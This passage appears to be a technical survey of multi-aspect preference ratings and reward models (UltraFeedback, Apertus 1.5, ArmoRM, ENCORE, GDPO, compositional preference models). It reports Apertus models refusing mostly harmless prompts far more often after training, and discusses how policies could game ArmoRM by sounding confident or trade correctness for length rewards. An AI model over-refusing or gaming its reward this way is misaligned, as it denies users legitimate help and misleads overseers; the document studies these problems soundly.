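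Later users typically made one DPO pair per prompt, matching the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. Many relied on the overall score, which contained an error. In late 2023 the company Argilla noticed hundreds of answers that had the top score of 10 but a scathing critique. It released a version of the data with pairs based on the average of the aspect scores, and Cui's team then corrected the overall scores.

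The team also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of three people on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a single person 59.7% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with one another (55% to 58%). Chance agreement would be 33%, because ties were allowed. The check covered only which answer was better, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's scores for honesty or truthfulness match people's.

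### One answer's path through Apertus 1.5

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the Apertus project, which publishes its training data and methods along with its models. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* how they built preference data for both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus 1.5.

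Twenty-four models, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest with 675 billion, answer each prompt. A judge, Qwen3-235B, then receives four separate requests about each answer, one per aspect. It may reply only with a digit from 1 to 5. The researchers do not use the digit itself. They read off the probability p_k that the judge assigns to each digit k and calculate the expected value:

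$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

An invented answer might receive these probabilities:

| Aspect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 4.75 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 4.20 |
| Honesty | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4.00 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.85 |

The answer's final score is the mean of its four aspect scores, 4.20. A rule called MaxMin then forms a DPO pair from the 24 answers, with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. It drops the other 22, probably including this one.

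This rule produced 245,898 pairs with very large gaps. The preferred answers average 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13, on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer that averages 4.9 is only 0.4 points short of the maximum total across the four aspects, so most pairs contrast an answer that is good at everything with one that is bad at everything. The policy can learn very little from them about how to trade helpfulness against truthfulness, and different weights on the aspects would hardly change that.

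The pairs also reflect which models wrote the answers. Three small models wrote 73% of the rejected answers, and models from the Qwen family wrote 76% of the preferred ones. The judge wrote 21.6% of the preferred answers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour its own answers.

### Which answers to pair

Xu's team say they chose MaxMin because it was the strongest rule in an earlier comparison. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 models answer the UltraFeedback prompts and used a judge to score the answers on the same four aspects. For each rule, they then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the pairs chosen by that rule, and trained a separate reward model on those pairs. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The four tests cover mathematics, following checkable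 instructions, truthfulness and general chat.

| Pairing rule | Answers rated per prompt | Mean gain, four tests | Gain, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

MaxMin was much better than the usual UltraFeedback rule, but three other rules beat it on the four tests. DRTS and DeltaUCB are the team's own methods. Both use a small model to predict each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and they send only two answers to the judge. DRTS draws a random value for each answer from its predicted range, then picks the answers with the highest and lowest values. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, based on the predictions.

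The rule with the highest mean used no ratings and simply assumed that the larger Qwen model's answer was better. Most of DPO's benefit here therefore came from a wide gap in quality between the answers, which doesn't require detailed scores. However, the rule produced the worst reward model in the table and did much less well when the team replaced DPO with two related algorithms. Its high mean also depends heavily on AlpacaEval, where it gained 31.6 points. MaxMin's mean depends heavily on AlpacaEval too, and MaxMin lowered the score for following checkable instructions by 1.6 points, although instruction following is one of the four rated aspects.

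### Dropping three of the four aspects

Only the 70-billion-parameter Apertus trained on the pairs described above. Both sizes then went through online DPO, in which the model wrote new answers during training. The smaller model wrote 12 per prompt and the larger wrote eight. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored the answers on helpfulness alone, and MaxMin selected one pair per prompt. The smaller Apertus therefore never trained on the average of the four aspects.

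The reason for dropping three aspects was that the scores moved together. Across 6,235,908 scored answers, the correlations between aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916. Some of this is to be expected, because a strong model scores well on everything and a hard prompt lowers every score. To remove both effects, Xu and colleagues used the ActiveUltraFeedback data, with 60,829 prompts and 30 models. From each score on an aspect, they subtracted that aspect's average for the prompt and its average for the model, then added back its overall average:

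$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \text{prompt average} - \text{model average} + \text{overall average}$$

The result shows whether a model did better or worse on a prompt than its general strength and the prompt's difficulty would predict. On these data the correlations fell from 0.749–0.849 to 0.641–0.748. A correlation of 0.7 means one aspect accounts for only about half of the remaining variation in another, yet Xu's team concludes that scoring one aspect is a safe simplification.

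To choose the aspect, the team tested how often Qwen3-235B ranked the better answer higher when it scored each aspect alone.

| Aspect | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 67.9 |
| Honesty | 75.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 74.6 |
| Instruction following | 75.7 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 71.5 |
| Truthfulness | 76.0 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 80.4 |

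Truthfulness had a slightly higher average over the three benchmarks, but the team chose helpfulness because it correlates more closely with the other aspects. Either choice is reasonable because the overall results are close. However, truthfulness is 12.5 points ahead on the hard items of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, so a separate truthfulness score would be most useful when style and substance conflict. Changing the judge made up for this difference, since Qwen3.6-27B scores 80.9 on the same items using helpfulness alone.

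The ablation doesn't test the average of all four aspects on these benchmarks or compare policies trained on one aspect with policies trained on four, and these two comparisons would settle the matter.

Training on these preferences raised the average over 37 benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 for the smaller model and from 55.3 to 61.2 for the larger. It also made both models refuse far more often. On a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, refusals rose from 7.6% to 79.0% for the smaller model and from 24.7% to 67.6% for the larger. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, but most of the added refusals are probably mistakes. None of the four rated aspects directly measures unnecessary refusals, so the ratings could easily fail to reflect the problem.

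### Are the correlations halo?

Apertus's judge scores each aspect in a separate request, so a high honesty score cannot influence the helpfulness score by appearing above it. But the descriptions of the aspects overlap: an answer with serious factual errors scores 1 for helpfulness however informative it is, a confident wrong answer scores 1 for honesty, and factual errors also lower truthfulness. A single mistake can therefore lower all three scores without a halo effect. Human ratings of correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 overlap for a similar reason.

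Detecting halo requires knowing how good the answer really is, or at least what other raters think of it. Subtracting prompt and model averages does not provide that information. All four scores should rise if a model happens to write an unusually good answer, but they would also rise if the judge merely liked the answer's tone, and one judge's scores are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used several judges to get around this. His audit, which he registered before collecting data, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. He fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which in its usual form predicts scores from

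$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)} = \theta_e - \alpha_j - \delta_c - \tau_k$$

θ_e is the general quality of essay e, α_j the severity of judge j, δ_c the difficulty of competency c, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching score k. The model predicts a score for every combination of essay, judge and competency, and the residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge tends to score the same essays higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, its residuals for those two competencies correlate. Sunkavalli's halo statistic is the average of these correlations over all ten pairs of competencies.

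The judges averaged 0.264, compared with 0.148 for trained people, which narrowly passed the test Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the people had scored different essays, written in English, on different criteria. When he had the judges score the same English essays as the people and fitted one model to all the scores, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median judge's figure was 0.19 and the two people's were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the median judge's was 0.37 and the people's were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli now treats the second comparison as the better estimate and considers the question open.

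Before the eleven language models were added to the calculation, the people's figures were between 0.00 and 0.26. They probably changed because θ_e reflects the consensus of all the raters. Once the models dominate that consensus, a person who has a different but reasonable opinion of an essay shows correlated residuals. If all the models overrate polished writing, however, that shared bias becomes part of θ_e and disappears from the statistic. The audit therefore gives no good evidence that language models show more halo than trained people, but it cannot rule out a bias that the models share.

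It does support asking about each competency in a separate request, as Apertus does for its aspects. Doing so cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Repeatability and ties

A judge that samples its score can give different scores from one run to the next. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges give overall scores to answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and others only 40–50%.

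Ties were an even larger problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the answer that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in over 42%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27%. Judges also gave high scores to nearly everything. On the ten-point scale, two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8.

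Apertus's expected values address both problems. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another answer 90% and 10%, the most likely score for both is 4. But their expected values are 4.4 and 4.1, and these values are the same on every run. Girrbach and colleagues found that, for most judges, expected values matched or beat sampled scores at picking the better answer, with average gains of up to five points. Expected values worked poorly for judges whose probabilities were badly calibrated, and failed for one specialised judge that did not follow the instruction to reply with only a digit.

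Sunkavalli's judges look more repeatable. Nine of the 12 reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the rest needed two. He compared the random variation between runs with the real differences between essays, using the sum of five scores, while Girrbach's team counted exact matches of a single score. His judges were consistent but not accurate, and averaging more runs made their scores steadier but did little to reduce their errors relative to human scores.

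### Matching judges to people

The largest of those errors was severity. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on the exam's 1,000-point scale, but their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation alone would not reveal the difference. Scores also changed by as much as 133 points between versions of the same product.

How severe the judge is matters little for Apertus, because one judge scores all the answers to a prompt and constant severity doesn't change their ranking. It matters much more for someone who keeps only answers with a helpfulness score above 3, or who mixes ratings from two judges.

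A small amount of human data can remove part of the judges' error. Without correction, Sunkavalli's judges had a typical error of 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error on ten human-scored essays reduced this to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't remove.

The closest evidence for HelpSteer2's five aspects comes from predicting another model's ratings rather than people's. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer a prompt and predict the score from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give its answer on each aspect. Training on 160 prompts reduced its average error by 0.25 to 0.66 points across their benchmarks. GPT-5.4 scored several answers to each prompt, so the training used more than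 160 sets of ratings. The result suggests that a model can learn a judge's scale from little data, but it doesn't show how many human ratings would bring that scale into line with people's.

### Judges agree more on aspects than on winners

Averaging four aspects assumes that they matter equally. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes. These were comparisons, not ratings, but they show that two judges agreed more often on individual attributes (88.2% of the time) than on which answer was better overall (74.0%). Even when they preferred different answers, most pairs of judges agreed on about 86% of the attributes.

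These figures count only clear verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped, which excludes many difficult cases. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time. Truthfulness is therefore not easy to judge even when judges are asked about it separately.

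Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute by using its attribute verdicts to predict its overall choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but weights differed between judges, and the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. One version of Google's Gemma weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, and another weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

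The team then replaced each judge's weights with new ones fitted to preference labels from 17 datasets, some made by people and some by models. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a smaller test of four judges, all four gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points with 256 labels per dataset, but two did slightly worse than before with 32. A few hundred labels per dataset may be enough to improve on a judge's own weights, though the method can't correct a wrong judgment about whether an answer is true.

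### What the ratings cost

The Apertus judge made about 25 million aspect ratings for the offline data (6.2 million answers on four aspects), almost 80 times the number of scores in the released HelpSteer2 ratings. Online training of the smaller Apertus needed another 2.9 million helpfulness scores. Eight nodes produced these 2.9 million in under 12 hours, or less than 384 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, each score cost about 0.04 cents. A person earning $20 an hour would have to rate about 50,000 answers an hour to match that cost.

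The estimate leaves out the compute needed to generate the answers, which is considerable when 24 models respond to every prompt. MaxMin requires ratings for every answer, so it is practical only with a model as judge. With human raters, DRTS and DeltaUCB, the rules from Melikidze and colleagues, would be more useful because they need ratings for only two answers per prompt. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Rating 5,000 pairs on four aspects takes 40,000 scores, an eighth of the number in HelpSteer2. However, the team has tested these rules only with a language model as judge.

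## ArmoRM: combining nineteen scores into one reward

Apertus averaged its four aspects, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models apply one set of weights to every prompt. ArmoRM, a reward model from June 2024, chooses new weights for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed it so that developers could see why an answer scored well, for example whether most of its reward came from its length. (The first author, Haoxiang Wang of the University of Illinois, is not the Wang who led the HelpSteer papers.)

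### Nineteen scores from one linear layer

The team started with a Bradley–Terry reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, that had already learned from comparisons. They removed its output layer and froze everything else. The frozen network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of 4,096 numbers, f(x, y), at the last token of the answer. As in HelpSteer2's reward models, a new linear layer then predicts one score per aspect, with a squared-error loss:

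$$\hat{s}_k(x,y) = w_k^{\top} f(x,y), \qquad \min_{w_1,\dots,w_{19}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{rated}} \big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - s_k(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Because everything else is frozen, this step is ordinary linear regression, and it ran on a CPU. The ratings determine only about 78,000 of the model's eight billion parameters.

The ratings came from eight datasets. HelpSteer supplied ratings on its five aspects, and UltraFeedback supplied ratings on its four plus an overall score. Helpfulness appears twice because people rated it in HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it in UltraFeedback, under different guidelines. Another dataset added five aspects of code, such as style and readability, and BeaverTails added a yes-or-no safety label. Most of the rest supplied scores for overall quality. The team rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1. No answer had ratings on all 19 aspects, so the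 loss skips the missing ones.

### Subtracting verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most of the aspect scores rose with the verbosity score, so any sum with positive weights would reward long answers. They therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$s'_k = \hat{s}_k - \lambda_k\,\hat{s}_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad \lambda_k \text{ chosen so that } \mathrm{Corr}(s'_k,\ \hat{s}_{\text{verbosity}}) = 0$$

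For ordinary correlation, the solution is λ_k = ρ_k σ_k / σ_verbosity, where ρ_k is the score's original correlation with verbosity and the σs are standard deviations. If helpfulness has a correlation of 0.6 with verbosity and its standard deviation is two-thirds of verbosity's, λ is 0.4. The team instead used rank correlation, which has no such formula, and measured it on UltraFeedback.

The correction removes the link with verbosity only on average over that dataset. On a particular kind of prompt, longer answers may still score higher, or the correction may penalize them too much. It also treats the whole link as bias, so if thorough answers are more helpful, they lose credit too.

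### Weights that depend on the prompt

A second network, the gate, reads the frozen model's features for the prompt alone. It has three hidden layers and ends in a softmax, a function that makes the 19 weights positive and makes them sum to one:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}(f(x))\big), \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,s'_k(x,y)$$

The team trained the gate on roughly a million comparisons from ten datasets, using the Bradley–Terry loss −log σ(β(R_preferred − R_rejected)). The multiplier β is also adjusted during training and starts at 100 because the rewards are close together. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

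An invented example with three aspects shows the effect. One user asks how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the first answer refuses while the second gives instructions. Another user asks for the solution to an equation, and the first answer is short and right while the second is long, polite and wrong. Suppose λ is 0.4 for helpfulness, 0.2 for correctness and 0 for safety. The gate weights helpfulness, correctness and safety at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the gas prompt, and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the equation prompt.

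| | Gas: refusal | Gas: instructions | Equation: right | Equation: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Safety | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness, corrected | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Correctness, corrected | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the safety weights | **0.85** | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
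| Reward with the maths weights | 0.53 | 0.65 | **0.76** | 0.38 |

Each set of weights picks the right answer to its own prompt and the wrong answer to the other prompt. Equal weights would pick the right answer to both, so the example shows how a gate works but doesn't show that a gate is necessary.

It also shows when good scores on other aspects can make up for a failure on one. If scores run from 0 to 1, and leaving the verbosity correction aside, a complete failure on an aspect with weight g lowers the reward by g, and all the other aspects together can add at most 1 − g. They therefore can't offset a complete failure on an aspect with a weight above one half. But the gate sets the weights from the prompt alone. If someone asks for a diet plan and the answer recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement, safety may have little weight because nothing in the prompt suggested a risk, and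 a helpful tone can outweigh the danger.

### How much the ratings contributed

The table gives ArmoRM's results on RewardBench. The overall score includes the older datasets at half weight, so NVIDIA's 340B model has 89.3 here instead of 92.0.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model that supplied the features | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
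| Nineteen scores, one learned set of weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| Nineteen scores, weights from the gate (ArmoRM) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Nemotron-4 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model and nearly matched a model about forty times its size. Combining the 19 scores with the same weights for every prompt accounted for only 1.3 of those points. The other 4.1 came from the gate, which was trained on comparisons.

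The features came from comparisons too. Substituting the formulas into one another gives

$$R(x,y) = v(x)^{\top} f(x,y), \qquad v(x) = \sum_{k} g_k(x)\,\big(w_k - \lambda_k w_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model has the same form, but with one fixed v. In ArmoRM, ratings determined the 19 directions that v can combine, while comparisons determined the features f and the mixture g. So the ratings supplemented the comparisons rather than replacing them. The two kinds of data were not fully separate, because more than a third of the gate's pairs came from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where the preferred answer is the one with the higher rating.

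A useful control would be a gate of the same size, trained on the same features and pairs but with 19 arbitrary directions instead of the 19 learned from ratings. Without it, we can't tell from the results whether the ratings improved accuracy, because the gate was also trained on new data. That data included 80,000 pairs from a collection of mathematical solutions marked step by step, which may explain part of the large gain in reasoning.

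### What the weights explain

The weights are easy to print but harder to interpret. On the model's documentation page, Wang and colleagues list the largest in magnitude for a request for synonyms of "beautiful". Code complexity has a weight of 0.20, verbosity has −0.11, and instruction following has 0.08. The verbosity weight is negative because of the correction.

The request has nothing to do with code, but ArmoRM computes a code-complexity score for every answer, even though it learned that score only from coding answers. The gate uses whatever helps it predict the winner, and on a list of synonyms the score measures some unnamed property of the text. The model did better on HelpSteer's five ordinary aspects for the same example, predicting 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3 where people had given 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. A developer can therefore put more trust in an aspect score on familiar kinds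 of text than in the weights as an explanation of why one answer won. The next case, compositional preference models, includes a direct test of such explanations.

The changing weights also make rewards harder to compare across prompts. A reward of 0.7 mostly reflects safety on the gas prompt but correctness on the equation, so a single threshold on R would mean different things for the two. The separate scores are better for filtering data.

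### Training policies with ArmoRM

The ArmoRM paper trained no policy, but others have since used ArmoRM to train policies. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, used only ArmoRM's combined reward to rank answers for its training pairs. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) instead used the separate aspect scores from ArmoRM's first stage as several, possibly conflicting, objectives. A Llama model with one billion parameters wrote two answers to each prompt.

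The closest evidence on reward hacking comes from tests of ArmoRM itself, not of a policy trained on it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) gave ArmoRM pairs of answers that differed mainly in one superficial feature. It scored more confident and more heavily formatted versions higher, and flattering versions much lower. Length had almost no effect, which is the aim of the verbosity correction. Each test used only two or three pairs, so these results are tentative and need follow-up. If they hold, a policy could raise its reward by sounding more certain, and the verbosity correction would not prevent it.

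### Fixed weights and ENCORE

Fixed weights apply the same trade-off between aspects to every prompt. With NVIDIA's weights of 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.80 for correctness, gaining 1.23 points of helpfulness always makes up for losing one point of correctness. Adding up the criteria of a checklist creates the same problem, as discussed in a later case.

ENCORE keeps fixed weights but sets them without any training or search. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had Llama 3 70B rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as respect for privacy. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, H_k, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96. ENCORE gives those rules less weight:

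$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

The penalty is mild. A rule that gives 90% of answers one rating and the other 10% a different rating (H = 0.33) gets only 1.9 times the weight of a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels (H = 1.61).

On RewardBench's safety section, ENCORE scored 88.5, against 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for an ArmoRM-style gate on the same scores. Most of its lead over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where ENCORE scored 91.9 and equal weights scored 79.4. The researchers did not train a policy.

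They also offer a theorem that high-entropy rules get almost no weight in Bradley–Terry training. But the theorem treats a high-entropy rule as one that does not rate the right answer higher, which does not follow from high entropy. A rule that gave every good answer a 5 and every bad one a 1 would never be wrong, yet it would have more entropy than one that almost always gave a 5. The pattern may be specific to safety, where most answers break no rule and a rare low rating signals a real violation. In HelpSteer2, ENCORE would probably give coherence more weight than helpfulness because coherence ratings vary less, even though helpfulness accounts for far more of people's choices.

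ENCORE also lets high scores on some rules offset a low score on another. Its ten weights are nearly equal, so breaking one rule completely lowers the reward by about 0.1, and scoring 0.11 higher on each of the other nine makes up for that.

### Targets that the user sets

*Steerable Pluralism*, which tested different combinations of preferences on HelpSteer2, lets the user decide at run time. The user does not supply weights but a target t_k between 0 and 1 for each aspect, such as high correctness and low verbosity. A language model scores the available answers on every aspect, and *Steerable Pluralism* selects the one closest to the target:

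$$y^* = \arg\min_y \sum_k \big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - t_k\big)^2$$

The model scores each answer once, and those scores can be reused for any target. HelpSteer2 has five aspects with five levels each, which gives 3,125 possible targets.

A score above the target counts as a miss here, so extra helpfulness cannot make up for an error. Because the misses are squared, missing correctness by 0.8 counts as much as missing four aspects by 0.4 each. An answer with a serious failure can still win if the alternatives are further from the target overall, and the method always returns one of the existing answers, even when all of them are wrong. The method does not train a policy, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model learned to write answers that match the target.

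### Normalising each reward separately

When a policy trains on several rewards with GRPO, the usual approach adds them up and then normalises the sum within each group of answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper, show that this can discard information. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages, the numbers that determine how strongly training pushes each answer up or down, are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer earns both rewards, the advantages are exactly the same. GDPO normalises each reward first and adds afterwards:

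$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

The second case now gives −1.41 and 1.41. A further step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. In tests on tool use, mathematics and code, GDPO generally balanced the rewards better than GRPO did.

This keeps more detail, but it is still a sum. In one of the paper's examples, two of three answers earn the first reward and the third earns the second. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, while GRPO gives none. GDPO's advantages are non-zero for each reward separately, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added.

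Separate normalisation can even make offsetting worse, because it magnifies rare successes. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and the only answer within the length limit is a wrong one. Summing the rewards gives one point each to the short wrong answer and the long correct ones. Under GDPO, the short wrong answer gets about −1.0 for correctness and 3.9 for length, a total of 2.9, while each long correct answer gets a total of 0.7.

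Changing the weights is not a reliable remedy. Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the share of overlong answers hardly moved. It clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. Length is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the policy learned to get that reward first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, so that brevity could not offset an error, worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

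### Lexicographic priority

A lexicographic rule goes further and ranks the aspects. A lower aspect matters only when the higher ones do not settle the order, as with letters in a dictionary. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) applies this idea to training without combining the rewards. Its method, LMOPD, first trains specialist models for the different rewards. The policy then writes an answer, and LMOPD checks the answer's rewards in order of priority. The first reward that falls short determines which specialist acts as teacher, and training moves the policy's next-word probabilities towards that specialist's. If no reward falls short, the answer causes no change. A further step removes any part of the correction that works against a higher-priority specialist.

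The researchers tested it on competition mathematics with a model of about 30 billion parameters. Correctness came first, then reasoning quality as rated by a judge, then conciseness. The table shows how much of the best specialist's gain each method kept, where 0% means no gain over the starting model.

| Method | Correctness | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | −458% | −154% | 356% |
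| GDPO, weights 25:1:1 | −32% | −2% | 91% |
| Other rewards paid only if correct | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters, 2:1 | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| LMOPD | 103% | 103% | 47% |

Equal-weight GDPO is a clear case of offsetting in a trained policy. The average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. The percentages look extreme because the best specialist gained only about three points of accuracy. That small gain also gives LMOPD's first figure a standard error of roughly 15 points. LMOPD also had an advantage because it learned from specialists that had already completed their own reinforcement learning.

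Strict priority also has a drawback. With five ranked rewards and four specialists, LMOPD kept about 90% of the gains on the top two rewards, but the policy scored slightly lower than the starting model on checking its work and on efficient reasoning. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that specialists late in the order may rarely be used.

Noise in human ratings would also be a problem for a strict order of aspects. Two HelpSteer2 raters typically differ by most of a point on helpfulness, so if helpfulness came first, chance differences in it would often overrule clear differences in every other aspect. A threshold, such as ignoring the lower-ranked aspects until correctness reaches 3, makes the rule less sensitive to noise. But if the rule then adds up the aspect scores of each answer above the threshold, better style can again make up for scoring 3 instead of 4 on correctness.

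## Compositional preference models: do named scores explain what people prefer?

ArmoRM prints a weight for every aspect, but the weights change with each prompt and are hard to interpret. A compositional preference model is simpler. A language model scores an answer on named aspects, and each aspect has one fixed weight. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, proposed it as a reward model that people could inspect and that a policy would find harder to exploit. It works in four steps:

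1. A prompted language model scores each answer from 1 to 10 on every aspect, with a separate request for each one.
2. The scores for each aspect are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each human comparison, one answer's scores are subtracted from the other's.
4. Logistic regression finds the weights λ that best predict which answer people preferred.

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big[s_k(x,y_1) - s_k(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

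This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of aspect scores as the reward. Eight of the 13 aspects are merits: helpfulness, specificity, factuality, relevance, readability, ease of understanding, sufficient detail and a grasp of the user's intent. The other five are faults, scored so that 10 means the fault is absent: bias, repetition, excessive length, ignoring the user's context and ignoring the user's individual preferences. The answer's length in tokens is a fourteenth input. Fitting the formula to the comparisons therefore sets only 14 weights, whereas training an ordinary reward model adjusts billions of parameters.

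In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. One answer attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci and places it in the Louvre. The other says that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. The table gives the five scores the paper prints for the GPT-3.5 version, with their fitted weights.

| Aspect | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Weight | Contribution to the lead |
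|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.91 | 0.86 | 0.246 | 0.26 |
| Sufficient detail | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Factuality | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.187 | 0.26 |
| Readability | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.184 | 0.12 |
| Considers the context | 2.59 | −0.24 | 0.043 | 0.12 |

These five aspects give the correct answer a lead of 0.76, enough on their own for a 68% chance of winning the comparison. The calculation is easy to follow, but the scores in it can still be wrong. For example, the incorrect answer's factuality score is 0.28 standard deviations above average.

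### Selecting hard for reward

Go and colleagues tested how well the model resists exploitation by selecting among sampled answers instead of training a policy. A small language model wrote up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, and each reward model under test picked the answer it scored highest. With more answers to choose from, the winner is more likely to owe its score to an error in the reward model. To detect this, they treated an existing reward model, trained on much more data, as the true preference. They trained the models under test on its choices, then checked whether its scores for the selected answers rose along with theirs as the number of answers grew.

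The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. It also shows how often Claude 2 preferred the best of 16 answers to a random one from the same set, this time with the best answer chosen by reward models trained on human comparisons. SHP is a dataset of replies from an online forum. The ordinary reward model is built on Flan-T5-XL, an open model with three billion parameters. One of the compositional models also uses Flan-T5-XL to produce its aspect scores.

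| Reward model | Correlation, HH-RLHF | Correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
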